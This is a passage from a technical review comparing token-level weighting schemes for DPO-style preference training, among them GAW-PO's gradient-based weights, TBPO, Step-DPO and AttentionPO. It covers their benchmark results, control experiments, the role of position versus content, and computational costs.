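The method in *GAW-PO* lowers the penalty on rejected tokens that resemble what the preferred responses teach, such as correct arithmetic in a wrong solution. It measures the resemblance with gradients. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that would make the rejected token at position $t$ more probable. The researchers compare it with $g_{\text{pair}}$, the direction that would make the preferred response in the same pair more probable, and with $g_{\text{all}}$, the average of these directions over the whole dataset:

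$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\, \langle g_t, g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\Big).$$

A high $s_t$ means that penalising the token would undo some of what the model learns from the preferred responses, so the token gets a low weight. All tokens in preferred responses keep a weight of 1. The scaled score lies between −1 and 1, which limits the weights of rejected tokens to between 0.27 and 0.73, and their average was 0.489. The method therefore roughly halves the total penalty on the rejected response as well as redistributing it.

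The halving alone has a large effect on training. If both responses open with the same tokens, those tokens no longer cancel, because they have a weight of 1 in the preferred response and about 0.5 in the other. Training therefore makes the shared opening more probable. More generally, the greater weight on the preferred response counteracts DPO's tendency to make both responses less probable.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. The average score was 39.9% before training, 41.0% after DPO, 40.6% after SimPO, 41.3% after TIS-DPO and 42.0% after GAW-PO. TIS-DPO's lead over DPO could be chance. GAW-PO's lead is larger than the variation between runs, but its learning rate was 0.00001, five times DPO's 0.000002. In a separate series where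 both used the higher rate, the two methods behaved similarly at the larger values of β.

DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, where GAW-PO had its best result. The researchers also trained two controls with β = 0.002. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO (%) | Same weight for all rejected tokens (%) | Random weights (%) |
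|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |

Halving the penalty uniformly was enough to prevent the collapse. Choosing the weights by content added another 2.1 points on average, more than half of which came from HumanEval+. The content weights brought no clear gain on the four mathematics benchmarks, although the method's motivating example was sparing correct arithmetic from the penalty.

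The benefit for code is still good evidence for content weights, because the uniform control removes the effect of the smaller penalty. The experiments on temporal decay had no such control.

### Preferences between tokens and between steps

All these methods keep the assumption that an annotator compares whole responses, and change only how the tokens contribute to the score. Nguyen and colleagues object that this never asks for the best choice at each point in the text. Their method, TBPO, assumes a separate preference at every position:

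$$P(y_{w,t}\succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s_{w,t},y_{w,t}) - S(s_{l,t},y_{l,t})\big),$$

where $s_{w,t}$ and $s_{l,t}$ are the two prefixes and $S$ is the value or the advantage of the next token.

Because the prefixes differ, the comparison needs a correction. In the value-based version, this is the difference between the two prefixes' values, which measure how promising each prefix already is. Suppose a 73% preference requires a log-ratio difference of 1 when β is 1. If the preferred prefix is already ahead by 0.6, the next token only has to account for the other 0.4. The correction is added to the comparison instead of multiplying a token's term, so TBPO isn't a form of position weighting. But it does reduce the credit for later tokens when earlier ones have already put a response ahead. A decay by position reduces it whether or not they have.

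Nguyen and colleagues report better alignment and more varied output than with DPO and earlier token-level methods. However, their model makes the doubtful assumption that the label for a whole response applies to every position, so a correct first line in a wrong solution counts as the loser of its comparison.

For mathematics, *GAW-PO* describes a more direct solution, a 2024 method called Step-DPO. It finds the first incorrect step in a wrong solution and compares the continuation starting there with a correct continuation of the same earlier steps. Everything before the mistake effectively has a weight of 0, and the weight starts at the first wrong step, wherever it occurs.

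Suppose a solution has 300 tokens and its first wrong step covers tokens 200 to 229, counted from zero. These 30 tokens have 10% of the total weight in DPO and 0.8% with γ = 0.98. Step-DPO starts its comparison at token 200. Both continuations follow the same correct steps, so the loss can't penalise those steps. In an ordinary pair, the two solutions may differ from the first word, and training then lowers the probability of the correct steps in the wrong solution.

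Step-level methods therefore come closest to testing the assumption behind early weighting. In a wrong solution, the first mistake matters more than the ones that follow from it, so order does matter, but relative to that mistake rather than to the start of the response.

The weights in *GAW-PO* show a similar pattern, even though no one marks the mistake. In the paper's examples, high weights tend to appear where a rejected response departs from what the prompt asks for, and tokens that only complete the error have lower weights. In one rejected answer that wrongly introduces a gene as a drug, the first piece of the gene's name has a high weight and the remaining pieces have low weights.

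### Position once content is known

Two of those examples start with the same token, which opens a block of code. Its weight is high in the example where the prompt asked for only the data, and low in the other, where the prompt made no such request. A rule based on position would have to give both tokens the same weight.

By contrast, attention peaks early largely regardless of content, because language models attend heavily to the first tokens of any text, an effect known as an attention sink. In the instruct model, the first token of a response received 8.25% of the attention given to that response, about 30 times as much as the average token. Huang and colleagues found that the opening tokens in their data were mostly stock phrases of little importance, contrary to the argument for early weighting. They therefore reset the first token's weight to the average.

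They also ran the experiment without this reset. Length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 60.8% to 61.1%, although they write that all the scores fell. Raw win rate fell from 58.3% to 57.3%, Arena-Hard from 52.1% to 51.6% and MT-Bench from 7.19 to 6.93. Giving the first token thirty times the average weight therefore brought no clear benefit. However, the test covers only one token, and an instruct model's first word may have little room for improvement.

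The reset doesn't remove the whole peak. The second and third tokens had 2.11% and 1.55% of the attention. After the first token's surplus is spread over the rest of the response, they still have roughly eight and six times the average weight. A decay with γ = 0.98, scaled to the same total over 360 tokens, would give each of them about seven times the average. AttentionPO's success may therefore come partly from an early emphasis that Huang and colleagues meant to remove, and their results don't separate this effect from the effect of weighting by content.

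Zhu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and *GAW-PO* all include no fixed decay in their main experiments. The results for TI-DPO, which blends a gradient-based measure of importance with a bell curve over token positions, come closest to a direct comparison. TI-DPO scored 40.9% in *GAW-PO*, about the same as DPO. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it barely improved on the untrained instruct model, with a length-controlled win rate of 35.4% against 33.6%. TI-DPO differs from DPO in other ways too, so these results don't isolate the effect of the curve.

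One could settle whether position matters beyond content by training with content weights, with a positional decay, and with the product of the two, all scaled to the same total weight. If the product did no better than the content weights alone, position would have been a proxy for content. The evidence so far suggests this is the case for code and mathematics, where the tokens that matter are scattered or late. The question remains open for chat, where the opening often sets the direction of the response.

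### What each rule costs

The main advantage of a position rule is that it needs only each token's position. The table lists what the other methods add to ordinary training.

| Method | Extra models | Extra computation | Main additional settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decay | none | none | γ and where the count starts |
| ConfPO | none | none | none beyond SimPO's |
| PORT | none | ranking the tokens in each batch | $c$ and $a$ |
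| AttentionPO | none | two forward passes per pair | layer, judge prompt, tokens to reset |
| TIS-DPO | two, or one model with two prompts | training the models and scoring every response with both | $k$, μ, $L$, $U$ |
| GAW-PO | a small untrained add-on for measuring gradients | one backward and two forward-mode passes per pair | size of the add-on |
| TBPO, value version | a small network on top of the model | training that network | design of the network |
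| Step-DPO | usually a strong model as judge | finding the mistake and sampling new continuations | choice of judge |

Computing the weights for GAW-PO took about 63 hours of GPU time, compared with 40 for a training run. A developer who trains repeatedly on the same data needs to compute them only once, but one who samples new on-policy pairs has to recompute them each time.

PORT depends on having enough tokens to rank. With a half-billion-parameter model, its win rate fell from 44.3% with 16 pairs per batch to 42.8% with four and 39.1% with one.

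ConfPO and PORT add almost as little computation as a decay, so saving computation is not by itself a reason to weight tokens by position. A decay does have one practical advantage over ConfPO: its weights stay fixed, while ConfPO selects tokens anew as the model changes. In a rejected response, training makes the selected tokens less probable, which keeps them below the average, so ConfPO tends to penalise the same tokens repeatedly.
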